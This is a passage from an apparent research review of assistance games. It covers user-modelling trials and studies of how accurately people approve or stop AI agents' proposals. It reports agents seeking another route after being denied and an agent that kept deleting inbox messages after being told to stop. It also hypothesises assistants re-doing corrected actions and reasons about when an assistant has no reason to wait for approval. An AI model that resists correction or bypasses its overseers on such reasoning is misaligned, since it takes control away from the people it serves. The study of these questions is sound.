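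A designer could let the assistant use its bias model to decide what to tell the user and what to propose, but not whether to obey her. The assistant could warn the driver about ice, remind the forgetful user what she saw, or tell the walker that the noodle shop is closed. If the assistant had misjudged a user's bias, she would get an unnecessary message and could still say no.

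## Trials in which people worked with an assistant

Most of the biased users described so far were simulated. In a smaller set of experiments, real people worked with an assistant that relied on a model of their behavior. These trials show whether a better user model makes an assistant more helpful. They provide much less evidence about the off switch, because participants rarely had one.

### A building assistant that can't see the plan

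*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the most ambitious of these trials. Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, and this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A user builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. She can see a translucent outline of the finished house, but the assistant can't and has to infer what she is building from her actions. Both players can move, place blocks and break blocks. They share a reward of +1 for each action that brings the grid closer to the finished house and −1 for each that takes it further away.

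This reward encourages the assistant to hold back when it is unsure, since placing a block that has a 40% chance of being right earns −0.2 on average. The assistant can still help early on with jobs that need little knowledge of the plan, such as digging out the foundation once the user has marked its outline.

Nobody can compute the best behaviour exactly in a game this large, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network by trial and error. They began with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the assistant built none of the house. Placing a wrong block loses points, and an untrained assistant places mostly wrong blocks, so it learned to do almost nothing. After several changes, including a reward that counted only its own actions, it built 7% of the house. They warn that this reward departs from the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might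 earn more by preventing the user from placing blocks that it could place itself.

The researchers' method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the user's plan from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. In each training game, the program picks a house at random and shows it to a simulated user but not to the assistant. A neural network takes the game so far as input and estimates which action the assistant should take, how many points the pair will earn, which block belongs in each position, and what the user will do next.

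The assistant uses these estimates to look ahead before it acts. It simulates an action, samples a likely move by the user from its predictions, and scores the result by averaging over the houses that are possible under its estimates. During training, it runs 100 of these simulations for each decision. Training then adjusts the network's estimates towards the actions that the search favoured, the points the pair earned, the real house and the user's real moves.

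The assistant learns what a user's first blocks indicate about the house she is building by playing many times with a simulated user, rather than by applying Bayes' rule to an explicit formula for the user's choices. If the simulated user builds in an order that people don't, the assistant will draw the wrong conclusions from a real person's first blocks.

### Eight simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight simulated users. Two learned to earn as many points as possible. One used PPO with some added randomness, which approximates a Boltzmann user, and the other used AlphaZero. Three more imitated recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the rest an experienced player helped without seeing the plan.

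The last three combined imitation with planning, using a method called piKL. These users look ahead for actions that earn points, but they are penalized for departing from what the imitation model would do. A Boltzmann user can be described in much the same way, except that the penalty is for departing from purely random choice rather than from people's observed habits.

| Simulated user | Error in predicting people who build alone | Share of the house built alone in 5 minutes |
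|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser (PPO, roughly Boltzmann) | 12.23 | 96% |
| Reward maximiser (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% |
| Imitates people building alone | 2.11 | 13% |
| Imitates people building with help | 2.13 | 18% |
| Imitates both | 1.89 | 17% |
| Plans, with habits of people building alone | 2.18 | 40% |
| Plans, with habits of people building with help | 2.25 | 42% |
| Plans, with habits from both | 1.98 | 44% |
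| Real people | – | 42% |

The error is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each action the person took. An error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of 15%. An error of 12.23 corresponds to about one in 200,000, which is worse than guessing evenly among the game's roughly 20,000 actions. The imitators predicted single actions well but built too slowly, probably because their small mistakes accumulated. The models that combined habits with planning predicted people's actions almost as well and built at a human pace.

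Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one assistant with each simulated user and paired every assistant with all eight users, for 100 games each. The assistants trained with the two reward maximisers did worst, and those trained with the piKL users did best. Laidlaw and colleagues take this to show what goes wrong when designers model people as rational or Boltzmann-rational.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards that conclusion. Six of the eight test users came from the same recordings, so an assistant trained with any of those six was tested mostly on familiar behaviour. The roughly Boltzmann user was also far too skilled, finishing 96% of a house in the time people took to finish 42%. A Boltzmann user whose noise matched real players might have trained a better assistant. The result is strong evidence against assuming that people are nearly rational, but weaker evidence against the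 Boltzmann formula itself.

### Sixteen people and four kinds of help

In the trial with people, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with the piKL user that drew on both kinds of session. In simulation, this assistant had built 26% of the house and cut the user's own building actions from 245 to 179.

They compared it with an assistant trained the way developers train language models. That assistant first learned to predict a simulated user's next actions from 10,000 games, without seeing the plans, and then learned to imitate the experienced player from the recorded sessions (supervised fine-tuning). In simulation, it built only 3% of the house, even though the team searched 540 combinations of training settings for the best version. But it had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from, and more might have narrowed the gap.

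Sixteen people each built one house five times. The first build was practice. They then built it once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with the AssistanceZero assistant and once with a human expert, in an order that varied between participants to balance out the effect of learning. Nobody told them which helper they had. They needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

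The trial is good evidence that an assistant can learn a detailed goal from imperfect people and save them work. But each participant worked from a fixed plan that the experimenters had chosen. Participants could be slow or clumsy in carrying it out, but they couldn't be wrong about what they wanted or want inconsistent things. The trial therefore tested the assistant on noisy behaviour, not on the incoherent or changing preferences that cause the most trouble in theory.

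The assistant also responded to corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, and when the user broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. This impressed several participants. The behaviour fits the theory, since breaking a block is evidence about the plan, just as an order is. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the behaviour but don't report how often the assistant accepted corrections.

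### Pilots who misjudge the controls

The earlier trials tested one part of the problem at a time, usually with a goal that everyone already knew. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studied people who try to reach their goal but misunderstand what their actions will do. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, apparently because they underestimated how quickly the craft would fall.

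The user model assumes that a player chooses sensibly, with Boltzmann noise, according to her own beliefs about the physics. The researchers knew where each player was supposed to land, so they could search for the version of the physics under which her choices made the most sense. The game was slower under that version than under the real physics. To help a player, the assistant worked out where she expected her thruster command to take the craft, then gave whatever command would take it there under the real physics.

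Players landed successfully far more often with this help and crashed far less. The assistant repeatedly replaced their literal commands, but they felt that it did more of what they meant. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant.

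For this kind of mistake, literal obedience serves the user badly, and a model of her false beliefs lets the assistant do better. However, the trial compared this help with no help, so it doesn't show that an assistant using the Boltzmann model with the correct physics would have done worse. The help also made the craft 30% slower on average, which may itself have contributed to the safer landings. The method depended on known goals. Reddy and colleagues found that learning a player's beliefs without knowing her goal was usually too difficult in practice, which is the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

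### Cooking with a partner who isn't like you

A player's mistakes help the opponent in a competitive game, but they hurt both players when the score is shared, especially if the partner planned on perfect play. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many onion soups as they can.

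Sixty people each played with one of three artificial cooks in five different kitchens. One cook had trained only with itself, another with a population of similar programs, and the third with a model that imitated people, based on about 16 games between human players in each kitchen. The cook trained with the imitation model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all five kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant.

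In one kitchen, AI cooks trained without human data acted as if everyone would walk round the counter in the same direction. When a person went the other way, they kept bumping into that person until the person changed direction. The cook trained with the imitation model usually adapted to the person's route when it carried onions, but it kept to the shorter path when it carried a plate to collect soup. People also learned to work around the cooks that didn't adapt, which may be why the gap between the two kinds of cook was smaller than in simulation. A team's score can therefore look acceptable because the person is doing all the adjusting.

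In a separate simulation, Carroll and colleagues trained two imitation models on separate halves of the same human data. A planning program did well when it knew exactly which model it was playing with. When it planned for one model but played with the other, it got stuck in loops and did much worse. The cook trained by reinforcement learning coped with the same mismatch. So how much a small error in the user model hurts performance depends partly on how the assistant uses the model.

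These cooks did not have to learn anyone's preferences, because every soup was worth the same to both players. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player whose preferences are not reflected in the score. The player dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup. A cook trained with varied partners that all played for the highest score adds onions anyway, and the mixed soup is worth nothing. The paper proposes including partners with unusual preferences in the training pool. Like the extra features that Milli and colleagues recommended, this gives the assistant another explanation for behaviour that would otherwise look like a mistake.

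An artificial cook can also be prepared to work with people without imitating them. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four artificial cooks in a ring-shaped kitchen. Only one, CoMeDi, did better than an expert human partner, and its advantage was barely statistically significant. The paper examines whether CoMeDi succeeded by finding one particularly human way of playing or by coping with many. Of the 5,000 situations that CoMeDi met while playing with people, 2,349 matched one specific way of playing with a probability above 50%.

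### Choosing the safer tower

Some people are consistently cautious about risk, and the Boltzmann formula cannot represent this. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) had ten people stack cups with a robot arm. They could build a stable tower worth 20 points or an unstable one that was worth 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower was worth one point more on average, but people chose the stable one in 75% of trials.

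With two options, a Boltzmann user picks the one with the higher expected score at least half the time, so no value of the noise parameter β can produce a 75% preference for the other. The robot with this model therefore predicted that people would build the unstable tower, and it often reached for the cup its partner wanted. The other robot used cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people have distorted perceptions of gains, losses and probabilities. It predicted the stable tower and kept out of the way. With this robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. People also felt more efficient, although their preference for working with it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

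The risk model fits a simple choice between two towers more closely, as expected, since it has more adjustable parameters. The stronger evidence for it is that its predictions changed what the robot did and made the work go faster. But the sample was only ten people, six of whom had worked with the robot before.

Kwon and colleagues also gave 30 people an online survey about driving up to a yellow light. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, most people chose to stop, although speeding up had the better expected result. In other questions, where one option was much better, they chose that option 93% of the time. This supports the assumption that people make fewer errors when more is at stake, which makes the Boltzmann model reassuring for the off switch. But the yellow light answers show that the remaining errors can be biased in one direction.

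The robot only had to predict which cup a person would pick up so that it could stay out of her way. It didn't need to know whether choosing the stable tower was a mistake. Someone who prefers a certain 20 points to a gamble worth 21 on average may just dislike gambling. An assistant deciding whether to overrule her would need to know whether her caution was an error or a preference, and it couldn't learn that just by predicting her choices more accurately.

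### Replacing the noise formula

Two other projects changed the formula to match how people behave. The Boltzmann model treats each option separately, so it predicts that adding near-copies of an option makes the user more likely to pick one of them. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 80 people who chose a path across a grid online. The participants didn't work with an assistant, so this was a test of prediction.

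When people chose between one good path on the left and one on the right, 47.5% went left. A second group saw the same two paths plus two more on the right that were almost the same as the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, but 41% went left. The alternative model, LESS, counts similar options partly as one and predicted 47.5%. The result clearly contradicts the Boltzmann prediction, but the second group had only 37 people, too few to show whether the small drop to 41% was real.

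The same flaw would mislead an assistant that learns from a user's choices. Suppose it shows her one seaside hotel and three nearly identical city hotels, and she likes both kinds equally. If she picks the seaside hotel half the time, an assistant that assumes a Boltzmann user with β = 1 concludes that she values it about 1.1 units more than each of the others. That apparent preference comes from the assistant's choice of which hotels to show. Bobu and colleagues also had people demonstrate movements to a robot arm. They report that their model made the robot's inferences more robust, but they had no independent record of what the people wanted.

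The other change is to model errors that persist over time. The usual formula treats a user's mistakes as independent, so one mistake doesn't help predict whether she will make it again. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, instead treat a person as choosing a whole way of acting, which she then sticks to. After a few of her actions, the model can identify her habits and predict that she will repeat them. They report that it predicts people, and helps machines collaborate with them, as well as models trained by imitation do, with far less data. An assistant with this model could treat the repeated refusals of the user who avoids unfamiliar restaurants as a single habit, instead of counting each one as new evidence of dislike.

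### Language assistants and simulated users

In the 2026 trials, the assistant is usually a language model, and the user model is another program that plays the user during training or testing. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), 283 people wrote about subjects of their choice with the help of two anonymous assistants, whose replies appeared side by side for at least five rounds. The experiment compared an assistant trained with a learned simulator of users, one trained with a different simulator, and the original assistant before this training.

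At every stage of the conversation, people preferred the assistant trained with the learned simulator to both alternatives more often than not. The assistant trained with the other simulator did about as well as the original. As in the Minecraft experiments, the benefit of training with a simulated user depended on the quality of the simulation, although the outcome here was which assistant people preferred.

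Other trials check the simulators themselves. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) had 45 people cook in a simulated kitchen with help from language models, partly to test whether simulated users behave like real ones. Beforehand, participants said how fast they wanted the assistant to work and how often it could interrupt them, and the experimenters passed the answers to the assistant. Asking people directly is a simple way to estimate how much trouble a question causes, which the theory usually assumes the assistant already knows. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) has some people act as users in a shopping task to check its simulator, and others take the assistant's place so that the researchers can compare models with human helpers.

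Most people's experience of AI assistants comes from chatbots trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers, and developers usually assume the raters choose by the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1. But this training does not solve an assistance game. The developers fit one reward to the ratings and train the chatbot to score well on it, so the training does not reward the chatbot for staying uncertain about what a particular user wants. It also gives little reward for asking clarifying questions, because the ratings usually concern a single reply, and it may even reward misleading the raters. Whether such a chatbot accepts or ignores a correction is therefore only weak evidence about the theory of assistance games.

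Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in a real assistance game. Each message would be a move, and a written task description, shown to the simulated user but not to the assistant, would replace the house plan. A second model would judge at the end whether the task was done. They argue that this training would give the assistant a reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive, because fooling the user wouldn't fool the judge. However, the user would still be a language model, and their own experiments show how much depends on the simulated user. The judge would also still have to interpret the description correctly, including what a person would want but didn't write down.

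### Correction and shutdown

The trials mainly measure how much the pair achieves, how much work or time the person saves, and how much she likes the assistant. Participants playing Overcooked in *CooT* (2025), for example, were told to serve as many orders as they could before time ran out. Those are reasonable measures of help. But the player in Lunar Lander can only fire thrusters, and the cooks in Carroll and colleagues' kitchens can only move, wait or handle objects, so neither can tell the machine to stop. Reddy, Carroll, Kwon, Laidlaw and their colleagues don't report how often people in their trials tried to stop or reverse the assistant's actions, or whether it complied.

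An assistant could score well on all the usual measures and still resist correction. Suppose the Minecraft assistant is 90% sure that a block belongs in a wall, and the user breaks it. If it estimates that she is 20 times as likely to break a wrong block as a right one, its confidence falls to 31%, and it leaves the gap. If it had started out 99% sure, its confidence would fall only to 83%, and it would have reason to put the block back. It would usually be right, and the house would be finished sooner. The average score would not show the cases in which it was wrong and she had to break the block again.

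Experimenters could measure this in the existing game by counting how often the assistant replaces a block that the user has removed. They could also add a stop command and record whether the assistant obeys it. Because they choose the plan, they can check each correction against it, which nobody can do outside the laboratory. They could therefore show some participants a plan with an error in it and see how the assistant treats a confident but mistaken user.

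## How well people approve and stop machines' proposals

The off-switch results depend on how much a user's verdicts reveal about whether a plan is good for her. Researchers can measure this if they know which proposals were good and which ones people accepted. Courts and employers have kept such records for years, because judges and managers can overrule the algorithms that advise them. More recently, researchers have studied people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending email or editing files.

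### Overruling an algorithm

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The pairs did better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person, and worse when it was the machine. An assistant deciding whether to defer compares the pair's performance with its own, so these averages suggest that involving a person lowers performance on tasks the machine does better.

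Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to repeat the exercise for generative AI, covering 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments, and some pairs divided the work between them, so neither average isolates the effect of a veto.

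A manager who overrules a hiring test comes closer to vetoing a machine's proposal. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs and rated them green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whomever they preferred, and on average they made 22% of the possible exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant over a green one. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. When a manager hired a red applicant first and a better-rated one from the same pool later, the later hire stayed 12–14% longer.

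If managers had overruled the test mainly because they knew something it missed, the people they hired as exceptions should have stayed in the job longer than the people they passed over. They did not, and Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers were often biased or mistaken. The study's data cover hires but not job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where a green (top-rated) applicant turned down the job. However, the pattern held in pools with enough green applicants to fill every job.

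The most detailed evidence comes from bail hearings. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss court or face a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. Because the algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases, overrides in each direction made up roughly a tenth of all cases, and the judges as a group did not lean toward release or detention when they overruled it.

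The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge who preferred to release more people didn't count as mistaken. By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than flipping a coin. An assistant would have no reason to wait for approval from people whose overrides were like these.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. An assistant should defer to them, but it could identify them only from how their decisions turned out, because they overruled the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for very similar defendants. The better judges seem to have used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The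 weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after a case in which another defendant was charged with a serious violent offence committed while on release.

Some override errors are systematic. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research in Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. An error rate averaged over all defendants would hide that these judges were over-cautious about one group.

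People can also follow a machine too readily. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions, perhaps because a judge who follows one has less to fear if the case goes badly. An approval obtained this way partly reflects the machine's own estimate, so an assistant that treated it as independent evidence would count that estimate twice.

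Algorithmic advice doesn't always have a strong effect. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after receiving such advice.

### Approving what an agent proposes

Some studies of agents report how often people approve harmful actions and how often they refuse legitimate ones, which allows a rough comparison with the theory. The comparison uses a user's refusal ratio, which is the share of good proposals she refuses divided by the share of bad ones she refuses. A perfect user scores 0 and someone who refuses at random scores 1. If a plan looks good on average, asking her is better than acting without asking when this ratio is below L/G, the expected loss from bad plans divided by the expected gain from good ones. L/G is 0.44 for the hotels worth between −40 and 60, and 0.012 for those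 worth between −10 and 90. The comparison assumes that her chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how good or bad the proposal is.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the agent may send an auditor only summary totals, but it asks to send a file it built from raw invoices. The request looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are both permitted. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, each given more help than the last. The last two columns of the table apply the off-switch formulas to each group's error rates.

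| What the reviewer saw | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions refused | Refusal ratio | Δ for hotels worth −40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 8% | 0.19 | 2.1 |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| Details, restriction and full log of earlier steps | 33% | 13% | 0.19 | 3.2 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 14% | 0.19 | 3.5 |

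Every group erred towards leniency, but the better-informed groups did so less. People with more information refused more harmful actions but also more legitimate ones, so the refusal ratio barely changed. The less confident hotel assistant would ask all four groups, gaining more from the better-informed ones, while the confident assistant would ask none. If harmful actions did 100 times as much damage as legitimate ones did good, asking would be worthwhile as long as more than about one proposal in 500 was harmful.

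The groups are small, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The extra protection also took more time, a median of 33 seconds per decision with the fullest help compared with 16 with the short description.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the overreaching actions and stopped about 6% of the required ones. Their refusal ratio was 0.10, which is better than in the volunteer study but still about eight times the confident assistant's limit.

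Another 35 people wrote standing rules before the day began. For actions such as spending money or deleting things, they chose whether the agent could always act, could never act, or had to ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach, and 60% of all overreach actions went ahead. Users who insist on being asked may therefore still approve most of what the agent proposes. Yan recruited some of this group after the random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

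The largest test had the least encouraging result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automated classifier, which Anthropic now uses in place of most such requests, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

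Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had no project of their own at risk. But the result fits with ordinary use, where users approve 97% of permission requests. If the 3% they refuse were all harmless, and they were as poor at spotting danger as the testers, the refusal ratio would be 0.22. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, asking would then be worthwhile only if that command would do more than about 220 times as much harm as an ordinary one does good. Deleting a company's database could easily do that much harm. An assistant may therefore have good reason to keep asking someone who misses six dangers out of seven, as it did with the lenient hotel user.

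### Fatigue, interruption and the size of the question

The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The β in the Boltzmann formula is usually a constant, but a user's reliability depends partly on how often the assistant has already asked her. Each question therefore makes the answers to later ones less informative, an effect that a game with a single plan leaves out.

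*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An assistant that learned from such approvals would learn the wrong preferences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. Asking users how closely they are paying attention may not help, because in preliminary research for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 people could describe lapses in their oversight but might not recognise them as they happened.

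Freedman and Gleave suggested making questions so small that users could answer each one reliably. Anthropic's figures give a reason to doubt this, because users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual actions. Nobody checked whether the rejected plans were bad, but users seem to think harder about a whole plan than about one step in it. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers also set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results, so approval records capture only part of their influence.

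People supervising an agent can also be too cautious. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes participants supervising an agent on websites with designs that manipulate visitors into unwanted choices. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent. They often avoided it by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which also ended any useful work.

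A correct refusal protects the user only if the agent gives up the goal as well as the action. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another path after a user denies them permission, much like the assistant in the 100-round game that ignored the shutdown order and proposed something else. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. She was right to tell it to stop, but the agent had no mechanism that forced it to obey.

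### Whether mistakes become rarer as stakes rise

The testers approved a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time. A Boltzmann user never approves a harmful plan more than half the time, so the Boltzmann model can't produce an 86% approval rate if the testers understood what the command would do.

Other evidence also goes against the prediction. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, varied how serious the consequences of a decision were. People avoided relying on an algorithm more often when the consequences were more serious, which reduced their chance of success in the most important decisions. According to *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), which combines 32 experiments, the interventions tested so far reduce this aversion modestly, with an effect size of 0.23, though accepting more advice is an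 improvement only if the advice is good.

In real bail cases, judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain, then returned to normal soon afterwards (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*). Defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed, so the pressure pushed decisions toward detention without making them more accurate. However, the added stakes were for the judges, not the defendants.

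In Yan's study, the people who decided on every action approved permanently deleting an old work file 35% of the time, as often as they approved a $12 insurance policy. They were more careful about a public post announcing that the user was travelling, which 21% approved. Yan didn't measure how much each action mattered to them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In the yellow-light survey by Kwon and colleagues, people nearly always chose an option that was much better, which seems to contradict all this, but the survey's questions told them the possible results. A person approving an agent's action often has to work out the stakes for herself. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with the full log approved 25% of the violations that they could recognise from the request alone, and 36% of those that they could recognise only by connecting the request with earlier steps.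 The Boltzmann model assumes that the user can see how much is at stake. These subgroups are small, but they suggest that where she can't, a fixed error rate may describe her better.

### Accuracy and the user's own preferences

Nearly all of these studies score people against an outside standard, but the theory is about whether a verdict matches the person's own preferences. A hiring manager may knowingly choose a likeable applicant who will leave sooner, which is a mistake for the firm but perhaps not for the manager. In Yan's study, 88% of the people who decided on every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The call counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many users may have been glad of it. Without that call, this group's approval of overreach falls from 40% to 32%.

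Yan also came closer than the others to measuring what people wanted for themselves. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would like an assistant to handle examples of these actions. When they decided on every action, the results matched their earlier answers 75% of the time. Counting every mismatch as an error gives a rate of 25%, just under the less confident hotel assistant's limit of 31% and about 20 times the confident one's limit of 1.2%. The true error rate is probably different, because people can change their minds and wanting to be asked first doesn't settle whether they should then say yes. In a third group, a model let eight of the 18 actions through without asking and left the other ten to the user. The results matched those people's earlier answers 74% of the time, so answering eight more questions brought hardly any gain by the participants' own standard.
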